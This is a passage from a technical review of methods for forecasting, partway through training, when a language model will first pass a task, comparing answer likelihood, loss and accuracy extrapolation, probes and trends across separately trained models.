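A sharp fall in a score may be an artefact of the test. When Ettinger and colleagues included special chat markers in a trial of instruction data, the model's score on GSM8K fell from 49.4 to 0. The model had started to write the markers in its answers, and the scoring program mostly failed to read those answers. With ordinary text in place of the markers, the score was 46.0. A developer who saw only the score of 0 might have cancelled a warning about an ability the model still had.

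### Does answer likelihood still mean the same thing after post-training?

A model that has learned to reason at length may write thousands of tokens before it answers. It restates the problem, tries an approach, finds a mistake and starts again. A reference solution from a textbook contains none of this, so the trained model may assign it a low probability even if the model can solve the problem every time.

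The likelihood of a reference solution is only a lower limit on the pass rate, because other solutions also count. Reinforcement learning with a checkable answer can widen the gap between the two, because it rewards any reasoning that reaches the right answer, whether or not it resembles the reference. Suppose this training lowers the average probability of each token in a 200-token reference solution from 0.8 to 0.7, only because the model now writes in a different style. The solution becomes about 400 billion times less likely, but the pass rate could rise at the same time.

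There is some indirect evidence that a change in training data can make a reference answer more likely without a similar gain in capability. *How2Everything* tests how-to instructions, where many different procedures can work, and treats the likelihood of a reference procedure as an unreliable measure of whether the model's own procedure is valid. Reinforcement learning with a judge that looks for critical failures raised the scores of three models by more than 10 points each. In a separate test, the researchers put evaluation material into the training data, which should make the reference answers much more likely, but a 7-billion-parameter model's score rose by only 3 points. The experiment reported the quality of the model's instructions but not the likelihoods, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

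Even ordinary fine-tuning can reorder models ranked by their pretraining scores. In *MaP*, Wang and colleagues trained 12 small models in different ways, then fine-tuned them all identically. When they ranked the models by whether the most probable answer to each question was correct, half of the 66 pairs swapped places after fine-tuning, which is no better than chance. When they ranked them by success within 16 attempts, 23 percent swapped. The extra attempts probably helped because they count correct answers that a model can produce but that aren't yet its most probable ones, and fine-tuning can make those answers more common. The experiment compared pass rates, so it doesn't test answer likelihood directly, and it included no reasoning training.

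*How2Everything*, by contrast, found that better base models consistently led to better models after reinforcement learning. Pretraining clearly still matters, and a likelihood trend could still help indicate what post-training has to build on. But none of these experiments measured the likelihood of fixed reference answers before and after reasoning training. The claim that likelihood stops tracking capability after reasoning training rests mainly on the argument about style and alternative solutions, which seems strong for long worked solutions and weaker for short answers.

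To allow for different styles, evaluators can let the model write its own reasoning and then measure the probability of a short final answer, averaged over many samples. But the finished reasoning often determines the answer, so the probability of the correct one will usually be close to 0 or 1. The measure then has little advantage over counting successes, and it takes more compute than the single pass that made likelihood attractive.

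### Repairing the forecast

The simplest solution is to restart the fit whenever the learning rate schedule, the data or the type of training changes. The developer keeps the old checkpoints for reference, fits a new likelihood curve to checkpoints from the new stage, and checks whether likelihood still maps to success in the same way. This avoids fitting one curve to two different processes, but the new fit starts with almost no data points. In OLMo 3's 32-billion-parameter run, five checkpoints 1,000 steps apart would take about 40 billion tokens at the pretraining batch size, which is 40 percent of mid-training.

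While the main run is still in pretraining, it is usually better to forecast the score the model will have after the change. At regular intervals, the developer branches off a short run that uses the planned learning-rate decay and late training data, then fits a curve to the branches' scores. The alarm then depends on when a branch would cross the threshold, rather than when the raw checkpoint would.

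The OLMo 3 team did something close to this when choosing its data, though not to forecast danger. It ran full 100-billion-token trials from earlier pretraining checkpoints. One trial with the final data mixture scored 57.1 in math and 27.7 in code, and the smaller model scored 59.8 and 31.9 after the actual mid-training stage. The trial scores were far better guides than the raw math score of 23.5 at the end of pretraining. But the developer has to know in advance what data it will use late in training. A forecast based on the team's first candidate mixture, which scored only 47.4 in math, would have been more than 12 points too low.

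For a quicker check, Ettinger and colleagues often used trials of 10 billion tokens, half from the dataset under study and half from the web. At the speed of the larger run, each would take less than two hours. In *MergeMix*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) further reduce the compute needed by training a separate copy of the model on each type of data and averaging the copies' weights in different proportions. The averaged models' scores put data mixtures in nearly the same order as real training did, with a rank correlation above 0.9, but were consistently offset from those of the trained models. A developer could use the method to find the mixture most likely to cause a crossing, but would then need to train a real branch to estimate when the crossing would happen.

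Ettinger and colleagues also instruction-tuned the models from their full trials before testing them again, and a developer could do the same with the branches. Brief tuning can't reproduce weeks of reinforcement learning, so the developer still needs to measure pass rates again once that stage begins.

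## How accurate are forecasts made from the early part of a run?

Researchers have tested forecasts of loss on hundreds of real training runs, and forecasts of accuracy on about twenty. An early warning requires a forecast of when a model will first pass a task it still fails, and there are very few tests of such forecasts.

### Three forecasts that are easy to confuse

A developer a fifth of the way through a run could make three kinds of forecast. The first is of the final loss, for example that the prediction error on ordinary text will end at 2.3 nats per token. The second is of accuracy on a task the model can already partly do, for example that its score on a multiple-choice test will rise from 45 to 60 percent. The third is of when the pass rate on a task the model still fails will reach a chosen level, for example 5 percent between 3.0 and 3.6 trillion tokens.

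Loss is easier to extrapolate than accuracy or pass rate because it has been falling since the first step. Accuracy can also be extrapolated once it is above chance, though it is noisier. If the model always fails a task, the pass rate stays at zero, and the developer has to rely on indirect measures such as answer likelihood.

A forecast can also have a low average error and still miss a crossing. Suppose a pass rate stays at zero for the first 90 percent of a run and then climbs steadily to 20 percent by the end. A forecast of zero throughout misses the entire rise, but its average error over the last four fifths of the run is only 1.25 percentage points.

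Even a small error in the predicted score can mean a large error in the date, because

$$\text{error in date} \approx \frac{\text{error in predicted score}}{\text{rate at which the score is rising}}$$

If a score rises by one point per tenth of the run, a two-point error moves the predicted time of crossing a threshold by a fifth of the run. In the pretraining of the larger OLMo 3 model, that would have been about nine days.

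### Final loss

*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test, which used 682 public training runs. Each forecaster received the first fifth of a run and predicted the curve at eight later points. Language models also received the run's settings, description and code. The study compares each forecast's error with the error from assuming the curve stays at its last observed value. A skill score of 0 means the forecast was no better than that assumption, and 1 means it was perfect.

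On the loss curves of 150 pretraining runs, the best language model, Claude Opus 5, had a skill of 0.70. LC-PFN, a small network that other researchers had trained to extend artificial learning curves, had a skill of 0.66, so the typical error of each was about a third of the error from repeating the last value.

These results depend on how much of the run the forecaster is given and how often the developer logged measurements. On a subset of 100 runs, LC-PFN's skill was 0.48 with a fifth of the run and 0.18 with a tenth, while Claude Opus 5's was still above 0.5 with a tenth. On 211 runs uploaded by members of the public, Claude Opus 5's skill fell to 0.31 and LC-PFN's to 0.07. Zhao and colleagues attribute much of this drop to sparse logs, which had about 7 measurements in each fiftieth of a run, compared with 59 in the curated set. A developer who measures answer likelihood at only a few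 dozen checkpoints in the first fifth of a run would have even fewer measurements than the sparse logs did.

*Scaling with Collapse* (2025) tested loss forecasts as a way to stop unpromising runs early. It compared extrapolating each run's final loss with using its current loss. Extrapolation had a much smaller average error in three of four sets of runs. The only large error came from a 1.7-billion-weight model trained with an unusually large batch size.

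A forecaster who knows about a planned change may be able to allow for it. Zhao and colleagues trained 72 small models, half of them with a code change that took effect only after the observed part of the run. Given a description of the change, the two strongest language models correctly picked which run would end with the lower loss in all 36 pairs. Picking the run that was ahead at the end of the observed part was right in only 46 percent of pairs. On 33 pairs that differed in the length of their final learning-rate decay, Claude Opus 5 was right 73 percent of the time, against 45 percent for picking the run that was ahead. These results are encouraging for developers who know their learning-rate schedule and late training data in advance, but neither change involved new data, and the trained models had only 124 million weights.

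### Extending a measure closer to answer likelihood

Loss on general text gives little information about a particular ability. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) extrapolated more specific measures. They ran worked solutions from stronger models through each checkpoint and calculated 80 statistics. One is the average log-probability of the solution's tokens, which is the answer likelihood adjusted for length. Another is how often the solution's next token is among the checkpoint's top five choices.

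For the 7-billion-weight OLMo 3 model, power laws fitted to checkpoints from the first quarter of pretraining and extended to the end had an average error of 3 percent of the statistic's range over training, across six hard reasoning benchmarks. This is fairly direct evidence that such measures can follow a predictable curve within a run, even on tasks where accuracy is a poor guide.

An error of 3 percent may still be too large to predict when a crossing will happen. In the worked example, the loss per token falls from 0.420 at 100 billion tokens to 0.060 at 10 trillion, so 3 percent of the range is about 0.011. If the extended curve is off by that much, the forecast of the 5 percent crossing could fall anywhere from 6 to 19 trillion tokens. As with an error in the floor, a small error moves the forecast a lot because the curve is nearly flat near the crossing.

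Patel and colleagues also chose a different statistic for each benchmark, whichever was easiest to extrapolate within the early checkpoints. Such a statistic may not be closely related to success.

### Accuracy on tasks the model can already do

In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a network called NeuNeu to forecast benchmark accuracy. (This is a different group from the one that introduced PassUntil.) They trained NeuNeu on 9,504 accuracy curves, one for each of 66 tasks in each of 144 DataDecide runs. The runs covered 24 datasets and six model sizes from 90 million to 1 billion weights.

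NeuNeu forecasts a model's accuracy from its accuracy at each past checkpoint, the amount of training between checkpoints, and the probabilities that the latest checkpoint gives to 256,000 tokens of ordinary web text. It returns a median forecast and four other points of the predicted distribution, which give an interval. The researchers tested it on 18 new runs, including Pythia models of up to 12 billion weights and a 7-billion-weight model with a different architecture. NeuNeu received accuracies from the first 20 percent of each run and predicted the rest.

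NeuNeu's mean absolute error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for logistic scaling laws, which use an S-shaped curve to convert average loss on web text into accuracy. When the researchers left 13 of the tasks out of NeuNeu's training, its error on those tasks was slightly lower than before. It also picked the better of two runs on a given task 76.6 percent of the time, compared with 63.7 percent for the logistic laws.

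The comparison between NeuNeu and the logistic laws gave each an advantage. Hu and colleagues gave the logistic laws the true future loss, which a real forecaster would not have. But they fitted those laws to other runs and didn't adjust them to the new run's early accuracies, which NeuNeu could use. They also left out the simplest forecast, that each accuracy will stay at its last observed value. It is therefore hard to tell how much of NeuNeu's advantage comes from predicting change and how much from knowing the accuracies already observed.

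Two reduced versions of the network help show which inputs matter. One used only past accuracies, and the other also used the average probability on the web text. The table gives the mean errors in percentage points for some tasks.

| Task | Logistic law | Accuracies only | Accuracies and average probability | Full NeuNeu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 4.01 | 0.92 | 1.79 | 0.51 |
| ARC Challenge | 3.20 | 1.57 | 2.20 | 1.41 |
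| CommonsenseQA | 4.68 | 3.22 | 4.63 | 2.59 |
| MMLU | 3.57 | 2.11 | 2.08 | 2.02 |
| BoolQ | 6.47 | 5.69 | 5.42 | 5.28 |

The version of NeuNeu that used only past accuracies achieved about 90 percent of the improvement over the logistic laws. Adding the average probability gave no overall benefit and made forecasts worse on eight of the ten main benchmarks. Individual token probabilities accounted for the remaining 10 percent. These probabilities are all for web text, so the experiment doesn't show whether the likelihood of correct answers would help. It would be useful to test a version of NeuNeu that uses answer likelihood.

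NeuNeu relies on past accuracies, which seriously limits its use for early warning. Before a model first passes a task, those accuracies are all zero, or all at chance on a multiple-choice test, so a run that will later learn the task can have the same accuracy curve as one that never will. The web-text probabilities might distinguish the two runs, but they contributed little even on tasks where accuracy was already changing. NeuNeu was also tested only on classification tasks, in which the model chooses from a fixed set of answers.

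NeuNeu's prediction intervals are more promising. The intervals meant to contain 80 percent of later accuracies contained 77.6 percent, so a developer could roughly rely on them for similar tasks. But that figure is an average over many tasks and checkpoints, and the intervals could be accurate on steady curves and still miss most sudden rises.

Patel and colleagues tried a much longer forecast for the 7-billion-weight OLMo 3 model. They fitted curves to checkpoints from the first 80,000 steps, about 6 percent of the run, and predicted accuracy at 1.4 million steps. Across ten multiple-choice benchmarks, the average error was 2.4 points using their solution-based statistics, 5.9 using general loss and 5.5 using the amount of training. But forecasts from the solution-based statistics were the best on only five of the ten benchmarks, and were off by 6.9 points on OpenBookQA.

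These curves predict accuracy from a statistic, and the test appears to use the statistic's actual value at the final checkpoint. A developer at step 80,000 would have to forecast that value too, so the error would probably be larger. The study covers one run, and its accuracy forecasts don't include the hard reasoning benchmarks.

### Pass rates during reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, developers often track the pass rate directly. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reported that an S-shaped curve fits the pass rate well as a function of the logarithm of compute. The researchers measured the pass rate every 100 steps, with 16 attempts at each of 1,000 held-out problems, and got more stable fits when they left out the earliest part of training. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found that, for mathematical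 reasoning, curves fitted to the first 30 percent of steps closely matched the rest of the same runs.

The broader test by Zhao and colleagues was less encouraging. On reinforcement-learning runs from more than 20 sources, the best language model had a skill of 0.43, while the best curve-fitting method in the main comparison had only 0.13. One reason may be that these runs varied much more in their methods, rewards and noise. An S-shaped curve can work well for a developer with a stable recipe and a carefully measured pass rate, but it may not work as well on other runs.

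Fitting an S-shaped curve also requires data from part of the rise. If every attempt has failed so far, many curves fit equally well, including one that rises soon and one that never rises.

### Estimating success from a checkpoint's internal states

Liu and colleagues instead trained a small network, called a probe, to estimate whether a checkpoint would answer a question correctly. The probe reads the hidden states, the numbers that each layer of the checkpoint computes while processing the question, so the checkpoint doesn't need to write an answer. They trained the probe on pass rates that they had estimated from a pretraining checkpoint's attempts.

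A probe's AUROC is the chance that it gives a higher score to a question the model usually gets right than to one it usually gets wrong. Random guessing gives 0.5. On an OLMo 3 base checkpoint with 7 billion weights, the best type of probe had an average AUROC of 0.79 over six benchmarks, compared with 0.58 for a fit based on loss.

The baseline in this comparison uses a fitted straight line to predict the share of successful attempts from the model's loss on the prompt, meaning the text of the question. It therefore tests whether a model does better on questions whose wording it predicts well, and on MMLU the baseline did slightly worse than guessing. That result isn't evidence against answer likelihood, because the baseline doesn't use the probability of the correct answer. The baseline also compares different questions at one checkpoint, whereas an early warning would come from tracking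 the same questions over time.

A probe trained on an early checkpoint kept most of its ability to rank questions at later ones:

| Model | Step at which the probe was trained | Step at which it was tested | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3, 7 billion weights | 200,000 | Last checkpoint | 0.75 |
| OLMo 3, 32 billion weights | 100,000 | 656,000 | 0.75 |
| Apertus, 8 billion weights | 400,000 | 2,627,000 | 0.74 |

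The probe still needs the later checkpoint's hidden states, so it only estimates what a model can do now. A developer could use it to notice quickly that a model has crossed a threshold, but it would give no advance warning by itself.

Ranking questions correctly is also easier than estimating the overall pass rate. Liu and colleagues added random noise to a checkpoint's weights, which cut its average score from 49.8 to 29.2 percent. The probe's estimate fell only from 51.6 to 45.6 percent, but its AUROC stayed at 0.76. If a probe underestimates a rise in the same way, it could miss a threshold crossing while still ranking the questions well. On Apertus, the earliest probe's mean squared error grew from 0.080 at its own checkpoint to 0.138 at the last one. A probe trained on the last checkpoint had an error of 0.109, so some of the increase came from using an old probe.

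The probe's main advantage is speed. Testing a checkpoint took about 3 minutes with the probe, compared with 47 minutes when the model had to write its answers. Collecting the training data and training the probe took 8.4 hours, so the method starts to save time after about 12 checkpoints. For a reasoning model, which writes much longer answers, each test was 232 times faster with the probe. Answer likelihood also needs only one pass per question and requires no probe training, so comparing the two methods directly would be useful.

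The probe has the same problem with first passes as the other methods. If the model fails every training question on every attempt, all the labels are zero and the probe can't learn to distinguish success from failure. A developer could train the probe on easier questions, but would then have to assume that the same internal patterns indicate success on the harder ones.

### Has anyone forecast a first pass?

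The closest study on ordinary language models is the fine-tuning work by Snell and colleagues. They used models whose accuracy was still at chance to predict where it would first rise above chance. Their method gives a probability distribution for that point. On GSM8K and MMLU, the distribution peaked near the true point and had a moderately long tail.

The forecast gives a level of general loss, so the developer would need a separate forecast of the loss curve to turn it into a date. Small errors grow considerably in this step. Suppose the loss falls by 0.05 nats each time the number of training tokens doubles. Their forecasts were accurate to within 0.1 nats, which would correspond to two doublings. If the forecast crossing is at 3 trillion tokens, the true one could be as early as 0.75 trillion or as late as 12 trillion. Rising above chance is also only the start of learning a task, and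 the model may reach the crossing level much later.

Changes inside the network may also give warning. Billa found that one measure of the hidden states changed before small models learned hard tasks. The measure indicated whether a model would learn a task, but not when it would do so relative to other tasks. Chance also limits any forecast of when a capability will appear, since *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* found that changing only the random seed could change the timing. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* scores forecasts of when abrupt gains will occur, and argues that the earlier work it reviews never did so.

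Attempts to predict failed training runs suggest how difficult the problem could be. Zhao and colleagues tested whether forecasting methods could tell 100 runs in which training eventually went wrong from 200 similar healthy ones. With one false alarm allowed for every five healthy runs, the best general method caught 41 percent of the failures. If only one run in twenty were heading for failure, about nine in ten of that method's alarms would be false. A first pass may be easier or harder to predict than a failed run.

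## Are trends within one run more reliable than trends across separately trained models?

Partway through a run, the run's own trend usually predicts when it will cross a threshold better than a trend across separately trained models does, partly because it requires less extrapolation. However, in the one study that compares the two at equal compute, finished small models gave better predictions. Separate models can also provide information that no single run contains.

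### What does each trend hold fixed?

Checkpoints from a single run share the same architecture, number of weights and random initialization, and their training text comes from the same source until any late change in the data. They differ mainly in how long the model has trained, although the learning rate usually changes too.

Separately trained models differ in size and usually in several other ways. For example, models of different sizes can't share the same random starting weights. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) note in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that giving two sizes the same seed number doesn't help, because the starting weights at one size have no meaningful relation to those at the other.

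The best learning rate also depends on model size. In *(Mis)Fitting*, Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) trained models with 12 million to 1 billion weights, and the smallest model's best learning rate was four times the largest model's. Using one learning rate for every size greatly changed the fitted trend. The method of counting weights can also matter. In one of the datasets they analysed, leaving out the weights that represent the vocabulary produced a trend that diverged increasingly at larger scales. Neither choice causes the same problem within a run, because the weight count never changes and the checkpoints already reflect the effects of a badly chosen learning rate.

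Forecasts within a run also usually extrapolate over a much shorter distance. Training compute is roughly six times the number of weights times the number of tokens. The number of weights is fixed within a run, so forecasting the end from the 20 percent point means extrapolating compute only fivefold. Bhagia and colleagues trained a ladder of small models using about 1 percent of the compute of the two target models, so their forecasts had to span a factor of roughly a hundred.

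Small errors in a trend grow the further it is extrapolated. If the gap between the loss and its floor shrinks as a power of compute, and the forecaster gets the exponent wrong by 0.02, the predicted gap will be off by about 3 percent at five times the compute and about 10 percent at a hundred times. Li and colleagues surveyed 51 papers on such trends and found no consensus on how far researchers can safely extend them.

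The within-run trend is therefore more reliable partly because it starts closer to the target model's final compute. A developer who is 1 percent of the way through a run also has to extrapolate a hundredfold, and a separate model trained with a fifth of the target's compute would be a much better guide than a tiny one.

### Which trend better predicts the final loss?

*A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (Choshen, Zhang and Andreas, 2025) provides the broadest comparison, using training losses for 485 models from more than 40 families, including Pythia, OPT and OLMo. Most of its tests set aside the largest model in a family, fitted the usual formula for size and tokens to the smaller ones, and predicted the largest model's loss over the later part of its run. Simply assuming that the largest model would do no better than the best smaller one gave an average error of 18 percent.

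Training the same model again with a different seed can change its loss by up to about 4 percent. Choshen and colleagues treat this variation as a practical limit on the accuracy of across-model forecasts, because these forecasts predict a typical run, and the developer's own run may be unusually good or bad. The variation should affect a within-run forecast less, because the early checkpoints already show some of the seed's effect.

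In the worked example where the pass rate reaches 5 percent at 10 trillion tokens, a 4 percent change in the loss on the reference answer would move that point to about 9 or 11 trillion tokens. The 4 percent figure comes from loss on general text, and the loss on answers to a hard task could vary more.

Choshen and colleagues also successfully predicted the largest model's loss from its own earlier checkpoints, but reliable estimates needed up to 30 percent of the run. They recommend that developers who can afford it train the large model itself for that long instead of relying only on small ones. The prediction then has to extend to a little more than three times the training already completed.

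Their forecasts from separate models varied much more in quality. In one test, they took the effect of model size from other researchers' work and fitted the rest of the formula to checkpoints of a single smaller size. With 1-billion-weight OLMo models, they predicted the loss of the 7-billion-weight model to within 1 percent. That is better than seed variation would normally allow, so some luck was probably involved. For the 175-billion-weight OPT model, the errors were much larger:

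| Size of the smaller OPT model | How many times larger the target was | Error in predicted loss |
|---|---|---|
| 8.7 billion weights | 20 | 37% |
| 13 billion weights | 13 | 25% |
| 30 billion weights | 6 | 15% |

Using several small models helped a lot. With the four smallest OPT models, the error was below 10 percent, and for Pythia they could reliably predict results for a model 34 times larger. They suggest using at least five models, because a single unusual one can distort the trend. Pythia's 2.8-billion-weight model did this, and cross-validation, which tests a fit on models left out of it, did not identify it as the cause.

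The two kinds of trend also work better together. Fits that included checkpoints from throughout each small run were more accurate than fits that used only the end of training. But very early checkpoints made the fits worse. For OPT and Pythia, errors of more than 15 percent fell to between 4 and 10 percent when Choshen and colleagues excluded checkpoints from the first 10 billion tokens.

Li and colleagues had less success with this approach. Adding mid-training checkpoints sometimes made their fits more stable, but the benefit depended on other choices. They were mainly studying how to divide compute between model size and data, and the answer may be more sensitive to the details of a fit than a loss forecast is. Still, their result is a reason not to assume that more checkpoints always help.

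This evidence favours the within-run trend for predicting final loss once a run is about a third complete. It doesn't show that within-run trends are more accurate when both methods have used the same amount of compute.

### Which texts will a large model memorize?

A study of memorization makes that equal-compute comparison possible. In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) tried to predict which training texts the 12-billion-weight Pythia model would memorize. They counted a training sequence as memorized if a model, given the first 32 tokens, reproduced the next 32 exactly.

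Biderman and colleagues tried to predict which sequences the finished 12-billion-weight Pythia model would memorize, using either finished smaller Pythia models or unfinished checkpoints of the large model. They predicted that the large model would memorize any sequence the predictor had memorized. Precision is the share of these predictions that were right. Recall is the share of the finished model's memorized sequences that the predictor had also memorized. They care most about recall, because a missed sequence could be someone's private information.

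The study reports the two kinds of predictor in separate tables. The table below pairs the predictors by compute, shown as a share of the full 12-billion-weight run's compute.

| Finished smaller model | Compute | Recall | Compute of the 12-billion checkpoint | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion weights | 12% | 0.554 | 16% | 0.500 |
| 2.8 billion weights | 23% | 0.658 | 30% | 0.575 |
| 6.9 billion weights | 58% | 0.795 | 58% | 0.711 |

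The finished smaller model did better in each pair, even in the first two, where the checkpoint had used more compute. The 2.8-billion-weight model also slightly outperformed the large model's checkpoint from 45 percent of the way through its run, which had a recall of 0.641. Precision was about 0.9 for both kinds of predictor.

It is unclear which sequences these recall figures cover. The study limits some of its correlation charts to the first 23 million sequences, because the earliest checkpoint had been trained only on those, but it states no such limit for the recall tables. If the tables cover the whole training set, the comparison is biased against the checkpoints, because they would be scored partly on text they hadn't been trained on yet, while the smaller models had been trained on all of it.

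A repeat of the experiment suggests this isn't the whole explanation. Biderman and colleagues also tested Pythia models trained for about one and a half passes through a deduplicated dataset. By 72 percent of the run, the 12-billion-weight model had trained on every text at least once, but its recall was still only 0.820. The finished 6.9-billion-weight model reached 0.807 with 58 percent of the compute. The larger model may have memorized some of the missing texts only on the second pass. The smaller models had also completed their learning-rate decay, which may have helped them.

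An earlier draft of the study reported much higher recall for the checkpoints because of an error in the analysis code. The current version corrects the figures and concludes that checkpoints are also poor predictors given the compute they require. However, the 2026 essay in which Biderman and colleagues argue for studying training dynamics says the result favours the checkpoints. Stella Biderman is the first author of both papers, and the essay's summary may reflect the earlier draft.

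The corrected figures support the essay only for very late checkpoints, which beat every smaller model (recall was 0.916 at 86 percent of the run). The figures don't support a general claim that checkpoints from a single run are more informative than finished small models.

The study used what a model had memorized at one checkpoint as the prediction for the finished model, without extrapolating any trend. A developer could instead track the likelihood of each text over several checkpoints and identify those heading towards memorization, which might find many of the texts that the yes-or-no test missed.

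At 16 percent of the run, about 92 percent of the sequences the checkpoint had memorized were also memorized at the end, but these made up only half of the final total. As a predictor, the checkpoint therefore had high precision but low recall. Memorization is only an analogy for dangerous skills, but if they behaved similarly, an early success would be a serious warning, while an early failure would be little reassurance.

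### Do small models predict reinforcement learning in large ones?

*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* tested both kinds of forecast on mathematical reasoning. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights. In addition to the forecasts from early training steps, they fitted a trend to models of up to 32 billion weights and used it to predict how the 72-billion-weight model would improve. Their main formula is

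$$\log L = -k(N)\log X + E(N), \qquad k(N) = \frac{K_{\max}}{1 + N_0/N}$$

Here *L* is the share of test problems the model fails, which the paper calls test loss, and *X* is the amount of compute or data. *E*(*N*) is the starting level, and *k*(*N*) is how quickly failures decline for a model with *N* weights. *k* increases with *N* but levels off at *K*ₘₐₓ. For example, if *k* is 0.12, ten times as much compute cuts the failure rate by 24 percent.

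Both kinds of fit gave similar values of *k*. For the 72-billion-weight base model, *k* for compute works out to 0.114 from the paper's within-model parameters and 0.122 from the parameters for smaller models. Ten times as much compute would lower a 60 percent failure rate to 46 percent with the first value and 45 percent with the second. For the version already trained to follow instructions, the two values were almost identical.

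But a developer who wants to know when the pass rate will reach a particular level also needs to know where it starts. The formula predicts how *k* changes with size, but it has no rule for *E*(*N*). The paper's appendix gives a more detailed alternative:

$$L = F(N) + \lambda(N) \cdot \frac{1}{1 + (D/D_0(N))^{\beta}}$$

Here *D* is the amount of training data, and *F*(*N*) is the failure rate that would remain after unlimited training. This rate falls as models get larger. *λ*(*N*) is the most that training can improve the model, and *D*₀(*N*) is the amount of data needed for half of that improvement. The researchers took the shared parameters from the smaller models, but they fitted *λ* and *D*₀ to the 72-billion-weight model's own results. Those two parameters determine how far the model will improve and when, so the researchers didn't forecast the timing from small models alone.

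It would have been difficult to do so. When the researchers fitted the formula to the first 30 percent of each run, *D*₀ didn't follow a clear trend with size:

| Model size | Fitted *D*₀ (training samples) |
|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | 5,110 |
| 7 billion weights | 3,726 |
| 14 billion weights | 4,555 |
| 32 billion weights | 3,576 |
| 72 billion weights | 5,862 |

A developer who assumed that the largest model would have the same *D*₀ as the 32-billion-weight model would have predicted its halfway point about 40 percent too early. The smaller models helped establish the shape of the curve, but locating the halfway point required results from the largest model itself.

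Repeated training runs differed noticeably too. Across three repeats, the standard deviation of the pass rate averaged 1.4 percentage points for the largest Qwen base model and 4.2 points for the largest Llama 3 model. These results cover only mathematics. Even the smallest Qwen models averaged a pass rate of 5 to 6 percent, so the results don't show whether either method can forecast a first success.

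### Would another seed have learned the skill?

Most across-model trends include one model of each size. Zhao and colleagues show why this can be misleading for abilities that appear suddenly. They trained 200 small networks at each of several sizes to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. Networks of the same size differed only in their random seed. Yet at many sizes, they split into a group that added the longer numbers well and a group that mostly failed, with few in between.

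The share of seeds in the successful group grew fairly gradually as the networks got larger, but the most common score jumped when that group became the majority. A researcher who trained only one seed per size could see either a sudden gain or steady progress, depending on the seeds.

An average over seeds can also be misleading. Suppose 60 percent of runs at a certain size learn a task and reach a pass rate of 50 percent, while the rest stay at zero. The average pass rate is 30 percent, but no run ends up near that. A forecast should instead give the probability that a model learns the task and its expected pass rate if it does.

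Failures among a few small models are also weak evidence of safety. If one seed in five would learn a task, three independent runs have a 51 percent chance of all failing. Models can also be too small for their results to indicate the odds that a larger model would learn the task. In the addition experiment, the successful group appeared abruptly once the networks had at least three layers, and networks with a single layer never learned to handle longer numbers.

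Zhao and colleagues still found two groups when they scored with a continuous measure. They recorded the prediction error on the worst token of each correct answer, which changes smoothly with the model's probabilities.

They then looked for the same pattern in language models. Training many of these from scratch would have been too expensive, so they took a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion weights, reset its last attention layer and its output layer to random values, and continued training on mixtures of news and MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. When MMLU made up 10 percent of the data, one group of models scored close to zero and another scored at or above the 25 percent expected from guessing. With the same mixture, models with 1.5 billion weights consistently scored around or above chance.

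Much of this split seems to come from the test's format. Models in the lower group failed to give valid multiple-choice answers, so they may have had knowledge that the test didn't reveal. Resetting the last layers of one trained model is also a limited substitute for repeating its whole training run.

Even so, the experiment gives some support to tracking answer likelihood. General training loss had a single smooth peak across the 80 models, with no sign of the two groups, but the groups were visible in the log-likelihood on MMLU. Likelihood still separated the models into groups when MMLU was only 5 percent of the data, even though almost every model had an accuracy near zero and the groups could not be seen in accuracy.

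A developer might therefore be able to use answer likelihood to tell whether a run is heading for success or failure, which a trend across other models can't do. But the study compared models at the end of training, so it doesn't show how early the likelihoods of the two groups separate, which would determine how much warning a developer would get.

### Do models learn skills in the same order?

Separately trained models may be a better guide to the order in which abilities appear than to when they appear. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* followed models from the Pythia, OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and LLM360 families through up to a trillion tokens of training, testing about 20 checkpoints of each on 91 simple tasks. Some tasks required a single operation, such as copying a word or naming a country's capital, and others combined operations, such as translating a word and then writing it in uppercase.

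For each model, the researchers ranked the tasks by when accuracy first reached 80 percent, then compared the rankings for 45 pairs of models. The average rank correlation was 0.81, where 1 would mean an identical order, and pairs ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. Models from different families, trained on different data, often agreed about as well as models from the same family. Copying came early, followed by simple changes to words, then translation and other tasks that require knowledge. The number of tokens needed for a given task varied much more between models than the order did.

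With a correlation of 0.81, two models would learn a randomly chosen pair of tasks in the same order about four times out of five, under a standard statistical approximation. The correlation may overstate how well the models agree on timing, because the researchers placed all the tasks a model never learned together at the end of its ranking. Two models that fail the same hard tasks will therefore look more similar, even if they learn the other tasks in different orders.

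The correlation also depends on how learning a task is defined. When the researchers counted a task as learned once a model reached a fraction of its own best score, instead of a fixed accuracy, the average correlation fell to about 0.5, and some pairs had almost none. They suggest that a weak model can reach half of its own best score early without being able to do the task. A fixed accuracy is therefore better for a warning based on the order in which tasks are learned.

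In 54 of 76 cases, a task that combines operations appeared no earlier than its parts. In another 19, the combined task appeared before one of its parts, and in the remaining 3 it appeared before both. A developer could use small models to find skills that usually come shortly before a dangerous one, and then watch for those skills in the large run. But a model that still fails one of the parts may already have the combined skill.

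The researchers also predicted how accuracy on a combined task would change over training, without using the model's results on that task. Their method finds tasks that produce similar internal activity and combines their accuracy curves. The predictions explained 68 to 84 percent of the variation, depending on the model. The method uses the other tasks' results from the same checkpoints that it predicts, so it doesn't forecast later accuracy. It also measures internal activity only on questions the model answers correctly, so a developer couldn't apply it to a task the model has never passed.

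### Is equal compute a fair test?

Before a run begins, it makes sense to compare the two approaches at equal compute, because the developer has a limited forecasting budget and can use it to train either small models or the first part of the large one. Biderman and colleagues found that when the budget was at least a tenth of the final model's compute, the best predictor of memorization was the smallest model that could use the whole budget without training on more tokens than the final run. When the budget was below about 1 percent, larger models stopped earlier were better predictors.

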